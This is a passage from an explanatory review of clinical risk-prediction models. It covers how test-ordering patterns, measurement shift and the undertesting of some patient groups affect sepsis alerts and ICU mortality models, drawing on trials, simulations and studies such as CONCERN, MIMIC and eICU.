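An alert can improve care even if its predictions aren't especially accurate, for instance by getting a pharmacist to the bedside sooner. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of randomised trials, makes the general point that the benefit may depend on the whole process from measurement to response, not on the algorithm alone.

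Epic relied on this kind of evidence when it replied to Kamran and colleagues. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and had seen 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Dutta and colleagues are sceptical of a study that reports the same 44% figure. The study compared patients before and after the hospital introduced the alert and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff became more aware of sepsis and diagnosed more mild cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would fall even if treatment stayed the same.

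Evidence is mixed on whether the warnings lead to faster antibiotic treatment. In a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital, patients whose clinicians received the warnings got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. A smaller study of just over 200 emergency patients, reported in The Hospitalist (2022), found little difference in the time to antibiotics. The randomised trial deserves more weight, but it tested an alert together with a particular way of responding to it, so it does not contradict the finding that the model was poor at identifying cases before doctors did in Michigan.

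A newer before-and-after study reports larger effects. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared 86,884 hospital stays before one health system began showing clinicians the scores with 14,254 stays in the four months after. The researchers trained models on the earlier patients to estimate what would have happened to the later ones without the scores. Among the later patients, in-hospital mortality was 1.21%, against an expected 1.82%, and 43.5% received antibiotics, against an expected 47.0%.

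A one-third fall in all hospital deaths is hard to attribute to a sepsis alert. Kamran and colleagues cite estimates that sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, so the alert would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths, or many from other causes. Sepsis was also less common in the later period, so the patients may have been healthier to begin with. The study did not include a comparison hospital that went without the scores over the same months. It gives some reassurance that introducing the model did not increase antibiotic use, but it can't establish how many lives the model saved.

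### Making a nurse's concern visible

Clinicians' suspicion can bias the data a model uses, but it is often well founded, and the person who suspects a problem may not be the one who decides on treatment. For example, a nurse may be uneasy about a patient at 2 am while the doctor covering the ward is busy elsewhere.

Nurses respond to signs that may not appear on a vital-sign chart. *Piloting a Nurse-Led Critical Care Outreach Service to Pre-Empt Medical Emergency Team* cites a systematic review of what makes nurses worry, which lists agitation, pain, a patient saying they feel unwell, and a nurse being convinced something is wrong without being able to say why. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a worrying value in red. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* notes that nurses write their concerns in comments throughout the electronic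 record, where colleagues rarely look at them.

The CONCERN early warning system (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) deliberately uses this information. Its premise, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado campus where one of its developers works, is that nurses change how they measure a patient when they are concerned. *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, reports that the model uses the frequency and timing of nurses' assessments, among other documentation patterns, to produce a new risk score every hour. The whole care team can see the score, so it can signal a nurse's concern to colleagues. Earlier research cited by Agniel and colleagues had linked the same kind of signal, extra vital-sign readings by nurses, to cardiac arrest.

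CONCERN's developers tested it in a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns groups of patients, rather than individuals, to a treatment. This suits a warning system because staff on a ward share a screen and talk to each other, and a nurse who saw scores for some patients might care for the others differently. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*, the trial ran for a year on 74 hospital units in two health systems and covered 60,893 hospital stays, about half of them with the system.

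In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with CONCERN and 0.95% in units with usual care, according to NEJM Journal Watch, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* gives the reduction in the risk of death as 35.6%. The raw percentages imply 42%, presumably because the analysis behind the lower figure adjusted for differences between the groups. Stays were 11.2% shorter and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower.

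Unanticipated transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, although the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed them among the outcomes the system was supposed to reduce. Deaths fell, so the most natural explanation is that staff moved deteriorating patients sooner. But this explanation came after the result, and the extra transfers use intensive care resources.

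Because the trial was randomised, it is considerably better evidence of benefit than any before-and-after comparison of the Epic model. But the control units had usual care, so the trial doesn't show why the system worked. Displaying risk scores based on vital signs alone might have done as well, if introduced with the same training and attention. Still, the result makes it difficult to argue that a model is useless merely because it relies on clinicians' behaviour. For a doctor who has not heard the nurse's concern, $C$ does not include it, so the score can contain new information for the doctor even though it contains none for the nurse.

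### Which uses can tolerate reliance on suspicion

Predictions that repeat what clinicians already suspect cause the least trouble in bed planning. A manager can estimate how many intensive care beds the hospital will need tomorrow by adding up the patients' predicted risks, and the total is the same whether a patient's risk is high because of a lactate result or because a doctor ordered the test. Clinical suspicion is arguably one of the best inputs for this purpose, since the doctors who suspect sepsis are often the ones who will ask for the bed. The predictions need to be well calibrated, and they would become unreliable if the hospital changed its ordering habits.

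In triage, which means deciding whom to see first, the usefulness of a prediction that repeats clinicians' suspicions depends on who is deciding. An emergency team that covers a whole hospital has not met most of the patients, so a ranking that combines the concerns of ward staff could direct the team well. But a patient whom ward staff have overlooked has few orders and may be ranked last. On arrival in an emergency department, patients may have no orders to rank them by. This can matter a great deal, as the second Epic model performed poorly in the first hour, before a blood count was available.

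This problem matters most in early diagnosis, which aims to find patients before their doctors suspect the disease. The model must be accurate in the period before anyone acts. For this reason, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, who made predictions from hospital bills, also argued for comparing models with what clinicians already know. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* describes a direct way to do this. The researchers counted how many sepsis cases their model flagged before anyone ordered antibiotics, and they evaluated it separately in septic patients for whom staff had ordered neither a sepsis screen nor a blood culture within 30 minutes of triage.

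An evaluation based on health records can only count sepsis that was recorded. If the label requires a culture and antibiotics, a patient whose sepsis every clinician missed counts as not having it, and a model that correctly flagged that patient would be marked wrong.

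## What happens when ordering practice changes

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are sick. Doctors order a test for 80% of the sick patients and 10% of the well ones, so 170 patients have the test and 80 of those are sick. A model that uses only whether the test was ordered assigns tested patients a 47% risk and untested patients a 2.4% risk, and both figures are correct. The hospital then starts testing everyone on admission. The patients are no sicker than before, so the true risk among tested patients is now 10%, but the model still assigns each of them 47% and therefore predicts about 470 cases instead of 100.

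This is an example of *measurement shift*, a change in the measurement process between a model's training data and the setting where clinicians use it. It can make a model wrong even if the patients and the disease stay exactly the same. By Bayes' rule, the risk among tested patients is

$$P(Y=1 \mid M=1) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)\, b},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of patients who are sick, $a$ is the testing rate among the sick and $b$ is the rate among the well. The model's 47% depends on the values of $a$ and $b$ in its training data. The table shows how the same model would perform, without retraining, under several changes in practice.

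| Who has the test | True risk if tested (model: 47%) | True risk if untested (model: 2.4%) | AUROC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of sick, 10% of well (as in training) | 47% | 2.4% | 0.850 | 0.212 |
| Everyone | 10% | no such patients | 0.500 | 0.648 |
| 40% of sick, 5% of well | 47% | 6.6% | 0.675 | 0.303 |
| Nobody | no such patients | 10% | 0.500 | 0.395 |
| 90% of sick, 5% of well | 67% | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.155 |

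When everyone has the test, the model's log loss is twice the 0.325 that the hospital would get by giving every patient a 10% risk. If testing halves among both sick and healthy patients, perhaps because of a shortage of blood tubes, the model's 47% risk for tested patients remains correct. But more of the sick patients are then untested, and the true risk among untested patients is almost three times the model's estimate. In the last row, doctors have become better at choosing whom to test, so the model predicts better than it did originally, even though its risks for both tested and untested patients are wrong.

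Some methods for handling changing data assume that a model's inputs may become more or less common while the risk for a patient with given inputs stays the same. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) points out that this assumption fails when the policy for ordering tests changes. Whether a test was ordered is one of the inputs, and the risk associated with an order has changed.

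### Why practice changes

A new protocol can change ordering practice overnight, for instance if an emergency department adds a test to the set triage nurses order for everyone. Payment rules can also change practice, as with yearly blood pressure readings in Britain. A pandemic can do so by changing hospitals' capacity, as in Tan and colleagues' study of COVID-19.

New record software can change the data even if staff keep measuring exactly as before. Moving a model to another hospital can change both the software and the measurement practices, including what a 5 am blood sample indicates about a patient. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that one successful test at a new site is not enough to show that a model works, because measurement procedures vary between places and change over time, and the model's performance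 will vary with them.

Developers can consider possible changes in ordering practice when they choose whether a model should estimate risk from the recorded values alone or also from the pattern of measurement. Catoire and colleagues say the choice should depend partly on how likely the causes of that pattern are to change before the model is in use. They left the question of how much such changes affect predictions to later research.

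### The curse of knowing

A prediction model can change what doctors measure. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, calls this "the curse of knowing" and gives cholesterol as an example. Family doctors often see no need to measure cholesterol in patients they consider unlikely to develop heart disease, so a model may learn to assign the lowest risk to patients without a value. But once doctors know that cholesterol helps to predict heart disease, they may start measuring it in patients they would not have tested before. A missing value then no longer means what it did in the training data.

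Groenwold thinks that whether a model changes what doctors measure depends on how they use it. If software runs in the background and flags high-risk patients, doctors may not know its inputs and may keep ordering tests as before. A score chart lists its inputs, so doctors who use one will probably change what they measure. Background software can still affect ordering, though. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to order a lactate test, and the model treats lactate orders as a sign of sepsis, the alert will raise the patient's next score.

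Groenwold illustrated the effect with 20,000 artificial people, each with two risk factors spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first, $P$, could appear in the record, but the second, $U$, never did. With $\sigma$ again squeezing its input into the range from 0 to 1, the chance of the outcome was

$$P(Y=1 \mid P, U) = \sigma(-5 + 3P + 5U),$$

and the chance that $P$ was missing was

$$\sigma(3 - 2P - 2U - 4PU).$$

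About 34% of the people had the outcome, and about half had no value for $P$. People with high values of both factors were the least likely to be missing $P$, as if a doctor had noticed $U$, such as the grey and clammy look in the earlier example, and ordered the test because of it.

He then fitted several logistic regressions and applied them to a second artificial population, in which he varied who had a recorded value. One model filled gaps with zero and added an indicator for whether the value was missing. Another used imputation, filling each gap with a plausible value estimated from the other data. The errors in the table are average differences between predicted and true risk, in percentage points.

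| Who has a recorded value | Indicator: AUROC | Indicator: error | Imputation: AUROC | Imputation: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as before | 0.699 | −0.4 | 0.622 | −0.5 |
| Everyone | 0.663 | +10.4 | 0.663 | −4.2 |
| A random half | 0.541 | −2.4 | 0.663 | −4.3 |
| Nobody | 0.500 | −15.1 | not possible | not possible |

While the pattern of missing values stayed the same, the indicator model did better than a model built and tested with everyone's value of $P$, which scored 0.663. It could do so because a missing $P$ gave information about $U$. When everyone had a value of $P$, the indicator model overestimated risk by about ten percentage points, much as the model in the opening example did.

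When the gaps became random, the model's AUROC fell almost to chance, but its average error was small because it overestimated risk for people with a recorded value and underestimated it for people without one, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. A hospital that compared only the average predicted risk with the observed case rate could easily miss this failure.

The imputation results are probably too favourable. The AUROC was implausibly the same with half the values missing at random as with none missing, probably because the imputation used each person's outcome, which a doctor wouldn't have when making a prediction. Groenwold does not recommend either method for general use, and says that developers should choose based on how they expect doctors to behave once the model is in use. His simulation does not show how often doctors change their behaviour.

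### A change of record software in Boston

An early study of real records found a severe failure, probably caused mainly by the way a hospital labelled measurements. The Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC replaced its intensive care software, CareVue, with MetaVision in 2008. The public version of MIMIC-III shifts each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy, so most researchers could not test models by year. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained permission to use the real years.

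The researchers studied 21,877 first stays in intensive care and used data from the first 24 hours to predict whether the patient would die during the stay. For each of 181 laboratory tests and vital signs, the models received the last value, an indicator of whether it had been measured, and the time since the last measurement. In one experiment, the researchers trained a new model for each year starting in 2003, using data from all earlier years.

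The new software gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for instance, went from code 211 to code 220045. In a dataset with one column per code, it looked as if staff had stopped measuring heart rate in 2008 and started measuring something else. The researchers grouped codes for the same quantity by hand, which reduced the 181 variables to 68, and compared this version with the original codes. The table gives the largest fall in AUROC between the first test year and any later year.

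| Model | Original codes | Grouped codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With the original codes, logistic regression had the smallest fall, but it had less accuracy to lose because its average AUROC was only 0.64, compared with 0.81 after grouping. GRU-D started to recover after about two years of data from the new system, perhaps helped by its built-in handling of missing values. The other models did not recover quickly.

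The grouping prevented most of the fall, so mismatched codes probably did more damage than any change in care. The smaller falls that remained could reflect changes in ordering, treatment or patients, which the study can't separate. It also doesn't show how much of the damage came through the indicators, because the models lost the familiar values at the same time. Some changes in recording were unrelated to the new software. In 2004, for example, staff suddenly began recording one blood pressure measurement more often.

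The usual way of testing models on MIMIC would have hidden much of this problem. A random forest using the original codes had an AUROC of 0.82 when Nestor and colleagues shuffled the years together, but averaged 0.76 when they tested it only on years after its training data.

### From one hospital to 204

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested more directly whether ordering patterns remain useful in a new setting. The task was to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, among patients still there at that point. Pike built a series of models, each with all the inputs of the one before. The three most important were:

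- a *snapshot* model, which mainly used the latest recorded values and had 42 inputs;
- a *trajectory* model, which added summaries of severity, trends and variability, for 326 inputs;
- a *pattern* model, which added the frequency and timing of measurements, for 510 inputs.

Pike trained the models on 7,762 patients from the MetaVision years of MIMIC-III. He tested them on 21,682 patients from 2013 or later at the same hospital, and on 43,878 eICU patients from 204 hospitals. For the eICU test, he used only inputs he could match between the two databases.

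| Model | Same hospital: log loss | Same hospital: AUROC | eICU: log loss | eICU: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 0.2979 | 0.849 | 0.3087 | 0.790 |
| Trajectory | 0.2843 | 0.870 | 0.2943 | 0.819 |
| Pattern | 0.2787 | 0.876 | 0.2953 | 0.818 |

The trajectories helped in both settings. Adding the ordering pattern lowered log loss by a further 0.00564 at the same hospital, less than half the reduction from the trajectories. In eICU, adding the pattern raised log loss by 0.00106 (95% confidence interval −0.00087 to +0.00355), so it may have helped slightly, harmed slightly or made no difference there.

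That average gives large hospitals more influence because they have more patients. When Pike gave every hospital equal weight, the pattern raised log loss by 0.00341, and the interval (0.00039 to 0.00644) no longer included zero. The pattern model did better than the trajectory model in 57% of the 79 larger hospitals and 48% of all hospitals, so a hospital choosing between them has close to an even chance of picking the better one.

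The ordering pattern was more useful when the training data came from many hospitals. When Pike trained models on some eICU hospitals and tested them on others, the pattern lowered log loss by 0.00402. In models trained on eICU and tested in Boston, it lowered log loss by 0.00541 for the MetaVision patients and 0.00381 for the later ones. The benefit remained when he cut the eICU training set to 7,762 patients, so it didn't depend on having more data. But adding the later Boston patients to the original training set did not give a clear benefit in eICU.

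Pike suggests that training on varied ordering practices helps a model learn which parts of the pattern are informative at most hospitals. This is plausible, because a habit peculiar to one hospital would predict poorly across a varied training set. But the databases also differ in their patients and in how they define variables, and Pike acknowledges that he cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of diversity. The two directions of transfer are also unequal tests, because both sets of Boston patients came from one hospital, which may happen to resemble many of those in eICU.

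The comparison doesn't fully isolate the ordering pattern either. A trend requires at least two readings, so the trajectory model's inputs may already have partly reflected how often staff measured a patient. Adding 184 inputs can also change how a model uses the others. The small gain at the same hospital therefore estimates only what explicit pattern inputs add, and the models may have relied on the measurement process more than that gain suggests.

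### Removing measurements and changing their timing

Pike also simulated changes in measurement by deleting data. He randomly cut patients' records to a half or a quarter of their measurements and recalculated all the inputs. In another experiment, he deleted everything from the 12 hours before the prediction. The table shows how much the pattern model's log loss differed from the trajectory model's when he trained and tested both in eICU. Negative numbers mean the pattern model did better.

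| Measurements available | Original models | After recalibration | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.00402 | – | – |
| A random half | −0.00067 | −0.00228 | −0.00375 |
| A random quarter | +0.00497 | −0.00021 | −0.00413 |
| None from the last 12 hours | +0.01795 | +0.00778 | – |

Recalibration adjusts only a model's final predictions. It restored some of the pattern's value when half the measurements remained, but not when the last 12 hours were missing. Retraining on records with the same share of measurements restored the advantage almost completely. However, the retrained models did worse on full records, where the pattern model's log loss rose by 0.00354 after retraining on half the measurements and by 0.01753 after retraining on a quarter.

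Pike concludes that the harm came from the mismatch between training and testing conditions, and that the thinner pattern was still informative. This is likely because the thinning was random. A patient with 80 measurements keeps about 20 and one with 40 keeps about 10, so the count still reflects how closely staff watched each patient. If a hospital instead put every patient on the same schedule, that difference would disappear and retraining couldn't restore it. In the opening example, a model retrained after the hospital began testing everyone would correctly give every patient a 10% risk, but couldn't tell them apart.

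Pike found a similar result when he combined the predictions of the two models trained in Boston. He used 10,909 eICU patients he had set aside to estimate how much weight to give each model. The pattern model's coefficient fell from 0.498 on full records to 0.257 with half the measurements and 0.091 with a quarter.

The timing of the remaining measurements mattered as well as their number. Pike kept about a quarter of each patient's measurements, choosing them either at random or so that they were spread across the 48 hours. For the Boston models tested in eICU, spreading them out lowered log loss by 0.00721 for the trajectory model and 0.04324 for the pattern model. Deleting the measurements from the last 12 hours raised log loss by 0.00708 and 0.03170 respectively, compared with deleting the same number at random.

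These experiments are reasonable evidence that a model with explicit timing inputs is more fragile when data go missing, for instance because a laboratory feed fails. They are weaker evidence about changes in clinical practice. If a ward measured patients half as often, staff would choose which measurements to drop, and would probably keep those for patients they were worried about. Changing which measurements remain also changes the physiological information, as Pike points out, so the effect isn't due to timing alone.

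### Studies of sepsis and kidney injury

Pike cites two other studies from 2026 with broadly similar conclusions. Yamamoto and colleagues found that models predicting death from sepsis transferred less well when they included inputs describing the measurement process. They studied a different group of patients but again used MIMIC-IV and eICU. Zou and colleagues found that such inputs added little beyond trajectories when predicting acute kidney injury in intensive care.

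*On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* (Singh, Sato and Ohkuma, 2021) reports a more favourable result for sepsis diagnosis. Singh and colleagues trained GRU networks at one US hospital system and tested them on 20,000 patients at another, using public data from the 2019 PhysioNet sepsis competition. When the model used a patient's whole intensive care stay to determine whether the patient had developed sepsis, adding measurement indicators raised the AUROC at the second site from 0.889 to 0.907 and made the predicted probabilities more accurate. Singh and colleagues conclude that indicators do not prevent a model from generalising in tasks of this kind.

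The second task, which was closer to bedside use, was to estimate the risk of sepsis every hour from the data available so far. The indicators lowered the AUROC from 0.766 to 0.757, but the confidence intervals overlap, so they may have made no real difference to the ranking of patients. The indicators led to earlier detection of some cases, but also to more false alarms.

One explanation for the difference is that Lipton and colleagues used data from whole stays, which include what staff did after they recognised the illness. Hospitals may respond to a known case with similar cultures and repeated blood tests, even if they differ in whom they test beforehand. If so, the result from whole stays is weak evidence that ordering patterns can support early warnings at a new hospital. Singh and colleagues tested the sepsis models only at the second site, so their results don't show how much accuracy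 either model lost when moved there.

The two hospital systems may have been similar. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) used the same public sepsis data and found that well-tuned models lost no performance when it split the patients by hospital. This shows that moving a model between hospitals does not always harm it, but it also makes these two sites an easy test of whether ordering patterns transfer.

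The competition had a third hospital system, whose data the organisers never released to the entrants. Singh and colleagues report that scores fell substantially there, and fell more for models with elaborate missingness inputs than for models with simple indicators or none. That fits Pike's results, but the entries differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of those inputs.

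### Estimating the effect in advance

A hospital that plans to change its testing policy can estimate the effect on a model from existing records. Thams and colleagues do this by giving some past patients more weight than others. In a simple version, each patient's weight is the probability of their test status under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one:

$$w = \frac{P_{new}(M \mid Y)}{P_{old}(M \mid Y)}.$$

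In the opening example, we can estimate the effect of testing everyone by giving each tested sick patient a weight of $1/0.8 = 1.25$, each tested well patient a weight of $1/0.1 = 10$, and untested patients a weight of zero. The 80 tested sick patients then represent 100 and the 90 tested well patients represent 900, which reproduces the new mix before the policy changes. But the estimate for all 900 well patients depends on 90 of them, so a few unusual patients could distort it. Thams and colleagues developed an approximation that avoids these large weights for small changes in policy.

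The same approach can find the most harmful change. Without limits, the worst case is a hospital that tests every well patient and no sick ones, which would raise the log loss in the opening example to 0.945. No hospital would do this, so Thams and colleagues limit how far testing rates can move.

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) takes the position of a regulator who wants to know which ordering patterns would make a sepsis model fail. It searches existing patients for the groups on which the model does worst, and compares a conventional model with one trained to withstand changes in ordering. Thams and colleagues warn that this kind of search can produce an absurd testing policy. In their laboratory example, the 20% of cases on which the model performed worst corresponded to a hospital that always tested healthy patients and never tested sick ones.

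Reweighting also assumes that patients whom doctors have not tested before would have results similar to those of tested patients with the same disease status and other recorded characteristics, such as age. If doctors previously tested only the sick patients who looked worst, newly tested sick patients will tend to have milder disease and less abnormal results. A model that also uses the test result could then miss more of them than estimated from the reweighted records.

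## Patients who are tested less

Measurement practices can differ between groups of patients within one hospital as well as between hospitals. *Undertesting* means that doctors test one group less often than another with the same underlying risk. This can bias a prediction model through the model's inputs, because a sick patient with few measurements may resemble a healthy one. It can also bias the outcomes the model learns from, because patients who have a disease but were never tested for it usually appear in the data as not having it.

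### Sparse records that resemble good health

Two people have diabetes and high blood pressure. One sees a doctor four times a year, so her record contains both diagnoses, several prescriptions and a long run of blood tests. The other has no insurance and has been to the hospital once, with a broken wrist. If most patients in the training data have good access to care, a model will learn that people with almost nothing in their records tend to stay well, and will underestimate the second patient's risk.

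The review *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* cites work by Conderino and colleagues on patients who had delayed care or struggled with its cost. Conditions these patients reported were often missing from their records.

Researchers rarely know what is missing, so the harm such gaps do to predictions is hard to measure. For *Mining for Equitable Health*, Getzen, Ungar and colleagues (2023) therefore simulated different amounts of missing data in real records to imitate different levels of access to care, two of them told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The models predicted poorly for patients with less access, and the harm was greater for Black patients than for white patients. Predictions of future hypertension and diabetes showed strong disparities.

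The simulation accounted for links between entries. A patient who never sees a doctor about diabetes will have neither the diagnosis nor an insulin prescription on record. If researchers deleted entries independently, the prescription would often remain and reveal the diabetes, so they would underestimate the harm. The size of the effect depends on how realistic the simulated gaps were, and the original records were probably already less complete for some groups.

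### Diseases that nobody tested for

Developers often take a model's outcomes from test results. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) point out in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that developers commonly label patients without a result as not having the disease. They do this because a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to anyone else.

Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups of 1,000 have a disease, and doctors test 80% of the first group and 40% of the second with a perfectly accurate test. If testing is unrelated to disease within each group, doctors find 80 of the 100 cases in the first group and 40 of the 100 in the second, so the recorded prevalence is 8% in the first group and 4% in the second.

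A model that can distinguish the groups will assign the second half the risk of the first. Insurance type or the number of past visits may reveal group membership even if it isn't an input. The model will appear well calibrated because the calibration check uses the same faulty labels. It will also rank patients wrongly across the groups. For example, a patient in the second group with a true risk of 15% gets a prediction of 6%, while a patient in the first with a true risk of 10% gets 8%.

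Doctors usually try to test the patients they suspect, which changes these figures. With an accurate test,

$$P(\text{recorded case} \mid \text{group}) = P(\text{sick} \mid \text{group}) \times P(\text{test} \mid \text{sick, group}),$$

so the labels depend on the testing rate among the sick. In every row of the table, doctors still test 80% of the first group and 40% of the second.

| Share of sick patients tested (first group, second group) | Recorded prevalence | Share of tests that are positive |
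|---|---|---|
| 80%, 40% (testing unrelated to disease) | 8.0%, 4.0% | 10%, 10% |
| 98%, 90% (well targeted in both) | 9.8%, 9.0% | 12%, 23% |
| 98%, 20% (badly targeted in the second) | 9.8%, 2.0% | 12%, 5% |

When doctors target tests well in both groups, a twofold difference in testing hardly affects the labels. If they target tests badly in one group, the labels are more biased than if they had tested that group at random. This could happen if a guideline describes symptoms typical only of the other group. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of heart failure, in which men more often report chest pain and women may have fatigue instead.

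Sick patients in one group can be undertested even when doctors test both groups at the same overall rate. For example, doctors might test 40% of the patients in each of two groups where 10% have a disease. If they tested 90% of the sick patients in the first group but only 40% in the second, the records would show the disease in 9% of the first group and 4% of the second.

Chang and colleagues warn of a feedback loop. Doctors who rely on the model's low predictions will test the less-tested group even less, so the next set of training data will contain fewer of its cases.

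### When undertesting distorts rankings

Chang and colleagues also examined when such labels make a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another. They found no gap in the idealised case where the groups have the same characteristics and the same link between characteristics and disease, and the inputs don't reveal group membership. In the example above, such a model would give everyone a 6% risk, which is too low by the same amount for both groups.

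They then simulated groups that differed in risk. Each patient had ten characteristics that determined a risk score, and patients with a score of at least 5 had the disease. Doctors tested everyone whose score was above a threshold and a small share of those below it. When the researchers raised the threshold for the higher-risk group from 5 towards 7, the difference in AUROC between the groups grew. When they raised it for the lower-risk group, the difference stayed at 0.01 or less, even at thresholds where doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases.

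The second result is only partly reassuring, because AUROC would not reveal that the predicted risks for the undertested group were too low. The simulated doctors were most likely to miss the mildest cases, so the remaining labels still helped the model rank patients correctly. In another simulation, the relationship between the characteristics and the disease differed between the groups. The gaps widened as this difference increased, because the testing rule no longer suited both groups.

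### Measured differences in testing

Researchers have found much smaller gaps in hospital testing rates than the one between 80% and 40%. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, studied emergency visits by Black and White adults, 336,824 in Boston and 541,310 in Michigan. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a blood count. But the White patients were also older and had more urgent triage scores on average.

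The researchers therefore paired visits by Black and White patients with the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score. This removed most of the difference, as the table shows. Positive differences mean that White patients had more tests. The differences were calculated from unrounded rates.

| Test | White patients, Boston | Black patients, Boston | Difference, Boston (points) | Difference, Michigan (points) |
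|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 | −2.2 |

Triage nurses may assess the same problem differently in Black and White patients, but the results were similar when the matching left out the triage score. If getting a blood culture in Boston was unrelated to infection within each group, these rates would make recorded infections about 8% less common among Black patients than among White patients with the same true prevalence. This gap is far smaller than the halving in the invented example, but it could affect many models. The actual bias could be larger or smaller, depending on which infected patients went without a culture.

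Differences in testing also depend on the stage of care. Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, studied 15,601 intensive care patients with sepsis in MIMIC-IV. After adjustment, the odds of a lactate test on the first day were 1.19 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.34), and there was no clear difference for Asian or Hispanic patients. Women had repeat lactate tests 6% less often than men, and patients with private insurance had them 7% more often than other patients.

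The study used the Sepsis-3 definition, which leaves out patients in whom nobody suspected an infection, so these results are only weak evidence against undertesting before a diagnosis.

Patients can also have the same kinds of test as others but less often, so their results are less recent. In Jeanselme and colleagues' study of MIMIC-III, women, Black patients and publicly insured patients averaged 5.2 to 5.7 test orders on their first day in intensive care, compared with 5.9 to 6.1 for their comparison groups. The number of different tests was almost the same. These averages do not account for how ill the patients were.

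### Learning when untested patients have no outcome

Developers can estimate untested patients' outcomes instead of treating these patients as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, begin with a model trained only on tested patients. They train a second model to estimate each patient's chance of being tested, $\hat{t}$, from the patient's characteristics and group.

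The method then alternates between two steps. First, tested patients keep their results, while each untested patient gets the model's current prediction as a provisional label, $q$. Next, the method retrains the model on all patients. For an untested patient with a new prediction $\hat{y}$, it minimises

$$-q\log\hat{y} - (1-q)\log(1-\hat{y}) - q\log(1-\hat{y}\,\hat{t}).$$

The first two terms pull the prediction towards the provisional label. The third lowers it, and does so more strongly when a test was likely. For example, if the provisional label is 30%, the prediction that minimises this patient's loss is 30% when the chance of a test was zero, 27% when it was one half and 23% when it was close to one. Predictions therefore fall least for the kinds of patient doctors rarely test, which counteracts the underestimate that ordinary training produces for them.

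The third term is intended as a counterweight. Under the method's assumptions, once we know a patient's recorded characteristics, the absence of a test gives no further information about whether the patient is ill.

Chang and Wiens evaluated the method on simulated patients, with 20,000 in each of the training, validation and test sets, and on a sepsis task that combined real MIMIC-III data with simulated testing policies. The simulations supplied true outcomes for untested patients, which real records lack. The method reduced the difference between the groups' ROC curves while keeping the overall area under the curve (AUROC) competitive with other methods. But it assumes that testing depends only on recorded information, so it cannot account for a doctor who orders a test because a patient looks grey and clammy.

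Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, do allow for such signs. Their model gives each person a risk score $r$ that combines recorded characteristics with an unrecorded part. The chances of disease and of a test are then

$$P(Y=1) = \sigma(r), \qquad P(M=1) = \sigma(\alpha r + b),$$

where $\alpha$ is how strongly testing depends on risk and $b$ represents other influences, such as a policy of inviting people over a certain age.

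The data alone are compatible with a wide range of estimates of untested people's risk, so the researchers add two constraints. They fix the overall prevalence at a known figure and assume that certain characteristics affect testing only through risk. For example, height might not affect whether someone has a cancer test once we account for their risk of cancer.

The researchers applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. Treating the untested women as healthy would imply an overall rate of about 1.5%, while assuming they had the same risk as the tested women would imply 3%. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%, based on national statistics, which implies a rate of about 1% among untested women.

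The researchers could check the predictions for untested women who attended a later follow-up visit. Cancer was 2.5 times as common in the fifth with the highest predicted risk as in the fifth with the lowest (4.1% vs. 1.6%). The AUROC was 0.63 for both tested and untested women, which is modest but similar to that of established models that use comparable information. Without the prevalence constraint, the model wrongly estimated that risk rises and then falls with age.

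The weak point is that the prevalence figure comes from national cancer statistics, which count diagnosed cases. If doctors across the country undertest a group, the published figure for that group will be too low as well. An overall figure such as 2% does not show how the undiagnosed cases divide between groups. The model estimated that Black and Asian women had fewer mammograms than their risk warranted, but both confidence intervals included zero.

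### How filling in values changes gaps between groups

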